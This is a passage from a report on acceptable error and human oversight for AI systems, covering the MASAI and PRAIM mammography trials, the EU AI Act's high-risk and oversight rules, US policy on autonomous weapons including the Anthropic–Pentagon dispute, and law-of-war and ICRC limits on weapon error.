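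After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Eisemann and colleagues had set margins of 10% for both measures, so at these rates they would have tolerated finding 0.57 fewer cancers and recalling 3.8 more women per 1,000.

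The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference in recall rates. Before adjustment, the recall rate was higher with the software, at 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4. Some radiologists had read the examinations tagged as normal in the new viewer and then switched to their old one for the rest, partly because the new viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together. The comparison group therefore had a disproportionate number of suspicious mammograms. Eisemann and colleagues had to abandon their original analysis and give the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group.

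An observational study can adjust only for recorded differences. If radiologists used the software more when they were less rushed, for example, the analysis would have attributed to the software some cancers they found because they had more time. Random assignment in MASAI probably evened out such differences. Eisemann and colleagues checked for remaining bias by testing an imaginary intervention that should have had no effect. They estimated an effect of 0.8%, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a bias of several per cent is still possible.

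PRAIM also had no results on interval cancers when it was published. The radiologists rejected more than half of the alerts they saw, and without follow-up nobody can tell how many of those women had cancer.

### Overdiagnosis

Finding more cancers is not always a benefit. Some would never have caused harm, and a woman with one of these may have surgery or radiotherapy she did not need. This is called overdiagnosis, and it differs from a false alarm because the cancer is real, and neither the radiologist nor the patient can tell that treatment was unnecessary.

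The concern is greatest for in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and may never spread. In MASAI, radiologists found 68 of these with the software and 45 without it. Hernström and colleagues reply that none of the increase was in the lowest grade, the least likely to progress, and that about half was in the highest. The software group also had more invasive cancers (270 compared with 217), including more of the aggressive triple-negative type (16 compared with 6).

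*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that most of the extra cancers suggest a real benefit because they were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a harmless, slow-growing cancer would often fit the same description. The concern is more serious in PRAIM, where radiologists using the software found one extra cancer per 1,000 women, of which 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ. The increase in invasive cancers was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

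Interval cancers give a rough check. In MASAI, screening found 76 more cancers in the software group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the remaining 65 or so would probably have turned up at the next screening round, and others may have been overdiagnosed. If the next round finds correspondingly fewer cancers in the software group, most of the extra detection was early diagnosis; otherwise, overdiagnosis is the more likely explanation.

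The higher sensitivity cannot settle the matter, because the researchers calculated it as the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of screen-detected and interval cancers. Sensitivity would have risen from 73.8% to 78.4% even if all 76 extra cancers had been harmless and interval cancers had not fallen.

### Other programmes, other software and loss of skill

MASAI's mammograms all came from one manufacturer's machines, and 16 mostly experienced radiologists in Malmö read them with one version of one program. Sweden also recalls few women, about 2% in the trial. A programme with less experienced readers or a higher recall rate might get different results. Some of these limits don't apply to PRAIM, which included 119 radiologists and machines from five manufacturers. But it also tested only one company's software, Vara's, and at least one of its authors is affiliated with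 Vara.

Software can also behave differently at a new hospital. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of Google's mammography software at 12 British sites, where it did not affect patients' care. Scores on live cases differed so much from scores on past cases that the researchers had to reset the decision threshold. In a system like MASAI's, such a shift would change how many women get a second reader. Transpara was calibrated to give about a tenth of examinations a score of 10, but only 7.2% got one in MASAI. A programme would need to monitor this share and also check for interval cancers, because the software could give the expected share of high scores but give them to the wrong women.

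The third objection is that radiologists who rely on software for years may lose skill or come to follow its wrong output. Because false alarms did not increase, Lång and colleagues saw no harmful automation bias, but they warned that over-reliance could develop over time. Hernström and colleagues note that the increase in cancers found was larger in the full trial (29%) than among the first 80,000 women (20%), perhaps because radiologists were learning to use the software. This is some evidence against a rapid loss of skill but little evidence against a slow one, because randomisation returned the same radiologists to unaided double reading in about half of their sessions, which kept them in practice. A programme that adopted the software everywhere would remove that practice.

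Reading fewer mammograms could also affect radiologists' skill. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggest that each reader read 3,500 to 11,000 mammograms a year. If a programme cut its readings by 44% and kept all its radiologists, someone who had read 5,000 a year would read only about 2,800. The programme could avoid this by screening more women or employing fewer readers, but having fewer readers would make it harder to return to double reading if the software failed.

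### Decisions by screening authorities

Researchers from both studies favour adoption. Gommers and colleagues conclude that programmes may consider using the software in practice. AuntMinnieEurope reported that Alexander Katalinic, one of the PRAIM researchers, has argued that the evidence justifies giving up human double reading when radiologists use AI.

European guidance was more cautious. In July 2026, the European Commission's guidelines still suggested double reading, preferably with AI support, and suggested that programmes not replace it with a single reader supported by AI. Both recommendations on AI were conditional and based on evidence of "very low certainty". MASAI's method falls between double and single reading with AI, since most women had one reader and those at highest risk had two.

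Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence revolutionises mammography screening* reports that Italian guidelines suggest using AI to decide which mammograms need one reader and which need two, and describes this as a first in Europe. The guidelines advise against simply replacing the second reader with AI. They are not binding on Italy's regions.

Britain decided to run its own trial first. The NHS launched the £10 million EDITH trial in November 2026 and plans to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Its registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast* (2025), describes three groups. The first has standard double reading. In the second, AI replaces the second reader. In the third, AI sorts mammograms into those that need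 one reader and those that need two, much as in MASAI. At least one person looks at every image, and cases with a very high AI score always go to arbitration, where one or more further experts decide.

EDITH will randomly assign one of several companies' products to each of about 30 screening centres, which should help to show whether the earlier results apply elsewhere. The researchers consulted representatives of patients and the public when setting the recall margin. They will accept up to two extra recalls per 1,000 women, and they consider one extra cancer found per 1,000 a worthwhile gain. Every woman whose cancer is found at screening has to be recalled, so a result exactly at both limits would mean one extra cancer found and one extra false alarm per 1,000 women.

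The main analysis will compare cancers found and recalls before the interval cancers are known. Counting interval cancers requires more than three years of follow-up or a second round of screening. Enrolment is due to continue until November 2028, so complete figures are unlikely before the end of 2031, and the NHS may have to decide without them whether to adopt the software.

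## Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers AI in search and rescue and clinical diagnosis, but not autonomous weapons. It entered into force in August 2024 and sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices at the top level, including social scoring. Most systems pose little or no risk, and few or no special requirements apply to them. The rules on human oversight and acceptable error apply to high-risk systems, the level just below the banned practices. They bind providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, and deployers, who use it.

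### Which systems are high-risk

Article 6 of the EU AI Act gives two ways for an AI system to be high-risk. The first applies if the system is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by a law listed in Annex I, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. Annex I includes the Medical Device Regulation, which requires outside assessment of most software that helps to diagnose disease.

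The second way is through a list of uses in Annex III. Point 5(d) covers software that evaluates emergency calls, dispatches emergency services or sets the order in which they respond to calls, and systems for triaging emergency patients.

Article 2(3) excludes systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Recital 24 explains that defence is subject to public international law, which the legislators considered a more appropriate framework. The Act therefore sets no oversight duties or error limits for targeting software, although attacks had the strictest threshold in the first section's illustration.

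| System | Provision | Status | High-risk rules apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical software that needs outside assessment | Article 6(1), Annex I | High-risk | 2 August 2028 |
| Emergency dispatch and patient triage | Article 6(2), Annex III, point 5(d) | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Exclusively military systems | Article 2(3) | Outside the Act | Never |

The exclusion depends on how a system is used, so it would not cover an army's detection software while a mountain rescue team was borrowing it for a search. Police work is harder to classify. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* points out that national security, which is outside the Act, is difficult to separate from public security, which the Act covers.

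According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), triage software can be high-risk under either Annex I or point 5(d). It comes under Annex I if it counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment, and under point 5(d) if it only orders the queue in an emergency department, without any clinical assessment. Article 43 lets providers of dispatch and triage software under point 5(d) check their own compliance, while an outside body checks triage software under Annex I.

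### Where a drone detector would fall

Point 5(d) doesn't mention drones or searches. The draft guidelines say that emergency first response services may include search and rescue organisations, but leave it to national law to designate them. A volunteer team could therefore count as an emergency first response service in one country but not in another.

Whether the detector is high-risk also depends on what its output is for. One of the European Commission's examples is a system that combines data from drones, rescue robots and responders to show a commander where casualties are. It falls under point 5(d), but because it presents facts without using them to rank casualties, the Commission would exempt it under Article 6(3), which covers narrow procedural and preparatory tasks. Another example, wildfire software that recommends where to send crews, is high-risk even though staff make the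 final decision.

The software used on Monviso is closer to the first example, because it marked odd patches and rescuers chose which ones to check. A program that ranked the sectors of a search area and recommended where to send the next team would be closer to the second. If a company combined both functions in one product, the guidelines would treat the whole product as high-risk.

The exemption is still open to doubt, because a detection is only an estimate. Article 6(3) exempts only systems that pose no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing decisions. The second detector used on the Nara images left 17,382 of them unflagged. If a coordinator treats the ground in those images as searched, the software has strongly influenced where the teams go next.

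The guidelines do not define "dispatching", so it is also unclear whether redirecting a team already on the mountain counts. A detector built into a drone might be high-risk as a safety component, because drones contain radio equipment, which is covered by a law listed in Annex I. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, ties that term to software whose purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. Finding a lost hiker arguably fits, but the detector would be high-risk only if the drone itself also needed outside assessment.

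A provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class just by requiring a person to review its output. Human review can only help to show that the system's task is preparatory. The provider makes this judgement, documents it and registers the system in an EU database. Under the European Commission's draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a detector that only marks images for people to inspect would probably be exempt. Its provider would have none of the high-risk duties described below, even if the detector often missed people in plain view. The Commission invited comments on the draft until 23 July 2026 and still listed it as a draft in September.

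### What overseers must be able to do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Providers can build them into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

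- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state

For a high-risk drone detector, the first requirement should include telling the coordinator that sensitivity may fall sharply at dusk. The last requirement, being able to stop the system, is harder to meet than it looks. A drone can land, but stopping the detector leaves people with thousands of photographs to inspect. A breast screening programme that has moved to one reader can stop its software safely only if it still has enough radiologists to return to double reading.

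Article 14 does not require a person to approve every output, and human supervision can be enough, depending on the risk. It is less clear how the article would apply to eye screening without a doctor's review. A family doctor can refer a patient despite the software's result, but usually can't tell from the photograph whether that result is wrong. Article 14 does not specifically require clinics to check a sample of negative results.

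The provision on automation bias is weak. Providers must enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the system's output, but they need not show that overseers catch its errors. A paragraph in the training manual might satisfy the wording without changing how clinicians read scans.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily assess whether oversight is effective. An inspector can test a stop button by pressing it. To find out whether a radiologist would notice a wrong "normal" tag at the end of a shift, the inspector would have to plant known errors among real cases and count how many the radiologist caught. Without such evidence, oversight may create what Gaube and colleagues call an illusion of human control.

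### The two-person rule for biometric identification

Article 14 is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as software that recognises a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum on the grounds that it is disproportionate.

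The rule requires human approval and is meant to reduce false alarms. Suppose each person wrongly accepts 20% of false matches and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones, and their errors are independent. One person would let through 20% of the false matches, while two would let through only 4%. But the share of true matches rejected would rise from 5% to almost 10%. Both changes will be smaller if the two people tend to make the same mistakes.

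That trade-off is sensible when a false match could lead to an arrest. It could do harm in a search for a missing person, where misses matter more than false matches. A volunteer rescue team that used face recognition to look for a particular hiker would need two people to confirm a match before acting on it, and the waiver for law enforcement would not cover the team. The team could still send someone to the spot because the photograph showed a person. An ordinary person detector does not identify anyone, so the two-person rule does not apply to it.

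The Act has no similar rule for medical images. For example, it does not require two radiologists to read a mammogram, even though a missed cancer can be fatal.

### What deployers must do

Article 26 requires hospitals and rescue services that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They can otherwise organise the work as they like. The Act does not specify how many cases one person may oversee or how many errors that person must catch.

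Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk to health or safety, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Where they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose. For a high-risk drone detector, this could affect how a team flies, because low, sideways video like that recorded in Nara would be poor input for a detector trained on photographs taken from above.

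They must keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be too short for breast screening, where MASAI needed two years of follow-up to count interval cancers. A programme that deleted its logs before then could find it hard to trace how the software had scored the women who developed these cancers.

The 2026 amendments relaxed a separate duty that applies to all AI systems. Providers and deployers now have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy among their staff, rather than ensure that staff have a sufficient level of it. The European Parliament and Council explained that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. Article 26 still requires training for people who oversee high-risk systems.

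### Acceptable error

The Act sets no general limit on misses or false alarms. Article 9 requires providers to manage risks throughout a system's life. They must reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, control those they cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The risk that remains after these measures must be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and overall. Providers must test the system against metrics and probability thresholds defined in advance. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which providers must declare in the instructions for use.

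VDE, a German association for electrical engineering, explains that the provider judges the residual risk and may not put the system on the market if that risk is unacceptable. Article 9 does not name who makes this judgment.

The Medical Device Regulation has a similar approach but takes benefits into account. Manufacturers must reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance between benefit and risk, and the remaining risk must be acceptable when weighed against the benefit to patients. Under this test, a manufacturer could defend eye-screening software that misses 13% of cases by showing that many patients would otherwise have no examination. Manufacturers of diagnostic devices must also state the limits of the devices' accuracy. Article 9 does not mention benefits, so a provider of dispatch software has less guidance on what makes a risk acceptable. It also does not mention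 cost, which ALARP takes into account.

The case for this flexibility is that no single error rate would suit every use. A minimum sensitivity of 95% would have kept the eye-screening software out of clinics, even though the software probably finds more disease than the existing arrangements. The same minimum would be too low for chest X-rays that no radiologist reads, where the software may miss a tumour. While the Act was still a proposal, *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* supported amendments that limited risk management to what was reasonable, on the grounds that the burden would be more proportionate. The final Article 9 covers only risks that providers can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

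The objection to this flexibility is that it leaves the main decision, how much error to accept, to companies that profit from selling the system and bear little of the harm when it misses someone. Two providers of software that listens for cardiac arrest in emergency calls could set minimum sensitivities of 70% and 95%, and both could judge their residual risk acceptable. No outside body has to review that judgement before sale. For medical devices, an outside body examines the manufacturer's reasoning, but the manufacturer still proposes the standard. Declaring accuracy helps buyers only if the test resembles their own conditions. A provider could truthfully have declared that the Nara detector found 91% of people in its benchmark, but that figure might not hold where a buyer uses it.

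Regulators could meet this objection by setting minimum performance standards for narrow uses, rather than one error rate for all AI. The EU already does this for laboratory tests that screen donated blood for HIV. It would be harder for searches, where sensitivity changes with light and terrain, but regulators could at least specify the conditions in which providers must test and report sensitivity. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* also concludes that the Act needs further guidance. The Act's flexibility is reasonable because it covers so many uses, but someone other than the seller should set the acceptable error rate for uses in which a missed detection can kill someone.

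### Application dates and missing standards

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I, postponed from 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. Medical software must comply with the Medical Device Regulation in the meantime. Systems already on the market when the duties take effect generally do not have to comply until their design changes significantly, so an old detector could remain in use without meeting them.

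Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, they had published only one standard by then, on quality management. Providers therefore still have no harmonised standard for human oversight. The Commission's draft guidelines help them decide whether a system is high-risk, but not how many people should watch it or how to test whether those people notice errors.

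The oversight rules for medical software could still change. The 2026 amendments allow the Commission to limit particular duties under the Act where a product law already gives equivalent protection. The Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce user errors, but it has no counterpart to Article 14, so the Commission would struggle to justify dropping the oversight duties on that basis.

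## Rules for autonomous weapons in the United States and at the United Nations

The EU's AI Act leaves weapons to international law, but no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments rely on the general law of war and on their own policies. The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. It binds the whole department, including commanders in the field. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic points out in *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* that the directive does not cover the CIA, which has also used armed drones abroad.

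### Human judgment in Directive 3000.09

The directive counts a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further input from an operator, even if the operator watches it and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. A missile fired at a formation that the operator has selected is therefore semi-autonomous, even if it steers itself for the last few kilometres, whereas a missile sent to look for any tank of a certain model is autonomous.

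Designers must build both kinds so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. It allows autonomous weapons to be developed under certain conditions, and these by definition attack without further human action. A commander away from the controls can also exercise the required judgment. Officials reviewing a design check that people can exercise judgment in the weapon's "planning and employment processes", so much of that judgment can come before launch.

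Suppose a commander sends a weapon to destroy air-defence radars in a valley within two hours. The commander has considered which radars matter, whether civilians live nearby and how reliably the weapon recognises a radar. If the weapon then finds and destroys four radars, the arrangement could satisfy the directive even though nobody approved each attack separately. The weapon must keep to the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or get further input from an operator.

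The directive does not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up this ambiguity. According to CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, the phrase has been central to the American position at the United Nations. In a 2018 working paper for the UN talks, the United States defended the phrase as deliberately flexible, because no single level of human judgment suits every weapon and situation.

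That defence is partly convincing, because a ship's crew can't approve each shot at a swarm of incoming missiles, while a planner with a day to choose among buildings can approve each target. But the directive doesn't connect the level of judgment to the time available, the likely harm or anything else a reviewer could check, so two reviewers could both follow the text and still disagree about the radar weapon.

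### Senior review and its exemptions

Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the weapons enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second.

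Before development, the reviewers check that the design accounts for risks to non-targets, that lawyers have done a preliminary review and that there are plans for realistic testing. Before the weapon enters service, they check that training and controls have proved adequate in practice, that someone will monitor changes in the operating environment, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review. A new environment can make a system less reliable, as when drone detectors trained on one kind of terrain are used on another.

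The table applies the exemptions to some typical cases.

| System | Senior review |
|---|---|
| Missile that attacks only targets an operator has selected | No |
| Supervised system that defends a base or crewed ship against a sudden missile attack | No |
| Supervised system that protects a deployed uncrewed vessel from enemy drones | No |
| System that only jams enemy equipment | No |
| Supervised system that selects and attacks people | Yes |
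| Weapon that searches an area for any tank of a given model | Yes |

Weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships are exempt from the senior review only if they target equipment, such as missiles and aircraft, and an operator can intervene. The exemption is meant for fast attacks, but their speed also makes it hard for operators to intervene, as it was for the crews of the Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Exempt weapons still need testing and legal review. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for other weapons in cases of urgent military need.

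The directive excludes some systems, including mines, cyber weapons and anything that is not a weapon system. It may also exclude software that only recommends targets, such as the software militaries used in the Gaza and Iran wars, unless that software is part of a weapon. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues that the definitions need an update.

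### Testing and "acceptable levels" of error

The directive focuses on "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Destroying an enemy truck that nobody meant to attack counts as an unintended engagement, but civilian deaths that a commander expected and could lawfully accept do not. A low rate of unintended engagements therefore does not imply a low rate of civilian deaths.

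Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt to it, and look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. After a software change, they must check that critical safety features still work. The evidence has to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon minimises the probability and consequences of failure. According to the directive's glossary, unintended engagements need only fall to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job. Designers don't have to reduce the risk as far as possible, which would mean a weapon that never fires. The directive thus allows for the harm that can come from failing to fire, such as when a defensive system lets an incoming missile through.

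The US Department of Defense's public policy gives no number for an acceptable level, but it makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. The department therefore expects someone to set limits. The British directive on dependable AI similarly leaves the judgement to officials.

A published error limit would let outsiders work out how much testing is needed to show that a weapon meets it. At the 95% confidence used in the first section, a limit of 1% would require about 300 engagements in a row without an error, and a limit of 0.1% about 3,000. Simulation can supply thousands of engagements cheaply, but the results are a good guide to the battlefield only if the simulated buildings, vehicles and enemy tactics are realistic.

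### American policy in 2026

In 2026 the Pentagon was reorganising to field autonomous weapons faster. According to Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, report that each armed service will also set up its own component.

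The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November that sets 7 January 2027 as the deadline for sending the president a nominee for commander and 1 October 2027 as the date for an initial capability. Congress must authorise a new combatant command, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if legislation doesn't pass. The approved mission is to build up cheap unmanned systems rapidly and win the "cost exchange" by destroying expensive enemy equipment with cheaper weapons.

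Directive 3000.09 applies to combatant commands, so the new command would have to follow it. Pressure to field large numbers of autonomous weapons quickly could leave less time for testing, and the directive's open-ended wording makes it hard to tell when testing is insufficient.

In Congress, the Senate Armed Services Committee has tried to make the wording more specific. Its draft defence bill for the 2027 financial year, completed on 10 June, keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes what the committee would add. Systems would have to:

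- allow supervision by human operators, with a way to intervene or end an attack
- include fail-safe mechanisms for manual control and give controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection

The first requirement goes beyond the directive, whose definition of autonomous weapons includes ones that nobody supervises. A weapon that loses its radio link in a jammed area might not meet this requirement. The committee would still require only human supervision, not human approval, except for nuclear weapons, where it would prohibit using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate one. The same bill urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies.

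If enacted, the committee's bill would also write the senior review into law and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository would be valuable for system-level oversight because near misses are more common than deaths and can expose a fault before it kills anyone. To calculate an error rate from the repository, analysts would also need to know how often each weapon was used. The bill would give the main testing duties to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

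### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The AI company Anthropic sought a firmer limit through its contract, wanting assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In a February 2026 statement, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the most advanced models were not reliable enough to run weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. He did not oppose such weapons in principle and accepted that they might prove important for national defence.

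The Pentagon insisted on being free to use the model for any lawful purpose. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, but it refused to let a supplier write that restriction into the contract. It then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a status that restricts the use of a company's products in defence work.

Anthropic sued, and the courts have reached different conclusions. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains that two designations rest on different laws. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security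 risk. The Next Web reported in October that the company had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

The two sides disagree mainly about who should decide when an autonomous weapon is reliable enough. Anthropic knows better than any customer how its model fails. The government argues that elected officials and commanders should decide how to fight within the law, and that they can't depend on a supplier who might restrict a system they are using. Anthropic risked losing sales by accepting less error than its customer would, whereas the concern under the EU AI Act was that a provider might accept too much error because it profits from sales. A limit on error set by a public authority would address both problems, and the Pentagon's directive already assigns someone to oversee setting one.

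### How the law of war treats error

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, imposes three duties on the people who plan and carry out an attack, but it sets no permitted percentage of mistaken attacks. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, states these duties most fully. The United States has not ratified the treaty but accepts many of its basic rules as customary law.

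Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives, and to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt. Proportionality prohibits an attack expected to cause civilian harm excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions require attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose methods that reduce civilian harm, and to call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military.

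These duties apply to decisions, which lawyers judge by the information reasonably available at the time, so an error count alone cannot show whether a commander broke the law. A commander who takes every feasible precaution may still hit a civilian lorry without breaking the law, while one who fires at an unidentified lorry without checking may break it even if the lorry turns out to be full of rockets.

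This works less well for software. When a soldier misidentifies a lorry, the error may be unforeseeable, but a developer who has tested an autonomous weapon can know beforehand roughly how often it will make that mistake. A commander who has seen the test results can't treat the mistake as a surprise. If one in ten of a weapon's attacks in towns hits a civilian vehicle, using it there would be very hard to reconcile with the duty to verify targets. At one in 10,000, using it might be easier to defend than sending a tired pilot. The law does not set an acceptable error rate between the two, and the judgement also depends on whether a safer method is available and what the attack is meant to achieve.

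Setting no numerical limit on errors has an advantage. If the rules permitted an error rate of, say, 1%, an army might feel entitled to one mistaken attack in a hundred, even when another minute of checking would have prevented it. The duty to take feasible precautions applies however low the error rate falls, much as ALARP does in workplace safety. Unlike with ALARP, however, no regulator can inspect the evidence before use.

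### Numerical limits for mines and cluster munitions

Arms law contains numerical limits for some mechanical failures. The clearest are in Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which governments are also discussing autonomous weapons. The protocol, adopted in 1996, sets limits in its Technical Annex for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. The mines must be designed so that no more than 10% of those activated fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a back-up that makes it inoperable, for example when its battery runs down. With both mechanisms, no more than one activated mine in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

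If an army scattered 1,000 of these mines, up to 100 could remain dangerous after a month and at most one after four months. If the self-destruct mechanism failed in the full 100, the back-up would have to disable at least 99 of them.

The United States once planned to limit the failure rate of cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs called submunitions. Under a 2008 policy signed by Defense Secretary Robert Gates, American forces would use only types that left no more than 1% of submunitions unexploded after arming, across the range of intended operating conditions, after 2018. At that limit, a rocket with 644 submunitions could leave about six unexploded, compared with 32 at a failure rate of 5%. In November 2017, shortly before the limit was due to take effect, the Pentagon replaced the policy and let commanders keep using older stocks until it had enough improved ones.

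Both limits concern whether a device stops being dangerous after use, not whether it hits the right person. A mine that self-destructs on schedule can still kill a farmer on its second day. Counting unexploded bombs on a test range is also much easier than measuring how often software mistakes a tractor for a tank, because the software's error rate changes with the season, the enemy's camouflage and the kinds of tractor in the area.

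The limits still weaken the argument that the law of weapons should not include numerical limits. The United States and Russia are both parties to the protocol that contains the mine limits. The 1% policy specified the range of conditions in which its limit applied, and a rule for autonomous weapons could do the same. A limit on target errors would have to apply in addition to the duty to take precautions, so that meeting the limit never excused a careless attack.

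### The Red Cross proposal and meaningful human control

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants a new treaty but has not proposed an error rate. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) starts from the premise that users of an autonomous weapon will probably not know exactly whom or what it will strike, or when and where.

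The ICRC would ban two types of autonomous weapon. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) describes the first as weapons whose operator cannot predict the outcome of using force because of how the weapons are designed or used. The second type targets people. The ban on these rests partly on an objection about human dignity, which would remain even if the weapons became more accurate.

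For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC's position since 2021 has been that states should limit:

- the types of target, for example to objects that are military by nature
- the duration, area and scale of use
- the situations of use, for example to places without civilians

It would also require effective human supervision, with people able to intervene and switch the weapon off in time.

The limits on area and duration can reduce errors even if the software doesn't improve. Suppose a weapon detects 90% of enemy tanks and mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank. The figures below are illustrative and assume that the weapon attacks everything it flags.

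| Place of use | Enemy tanks | Civilian vehicles | Correct attacks | Mistaken attacks | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty desert | 20 | 50 | 18 | 0.05 | 99.7% |
| Busy road | 20 | 5,000 | 18 | 5 | 78% |

The illustrative error weights in the first section justified an attack only when the alarm was at least 98% likely to be right. With the same software, the weapon meets that threshold in the desert but not on the road. Leaving it active for longer also makes an alarm less likely to be right, because more civilians drive past. A specificity limit alone would treat the weapon as equally safe in the desert and on the road.

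The limits are less helpful where fighters and civilians share the same streets. There, confining the weapon to places without civilians would rule it out altogether. The ICRC intends this, but it is also one reason some armed forces object.

The ICRC describes the aim of such rules as preserving "meaningful human control" over the use of force. The phrase has no agreed legal definition. In most accounts, it means the people using a weapon understand how it works, can foresee its effects where they use it, can limit what it attacks and for how long, and can be held responsible for the result. Many versions also require that they be able to intervene. A commander could have meaningful control without approving each attack, for example if the weapon were confined to an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes. An operator who approved 100 targets an hour without time to examine them would have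 very little control.

American officials prefer the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" to "control". Their phrase emphasizes the decision that people make, whereas "control" also implies that the weapon will do what they decided. A commander who misunderstands the weapon lacks control over it, even after exercising careful judgment.

### The UN negotiations up to September 2026

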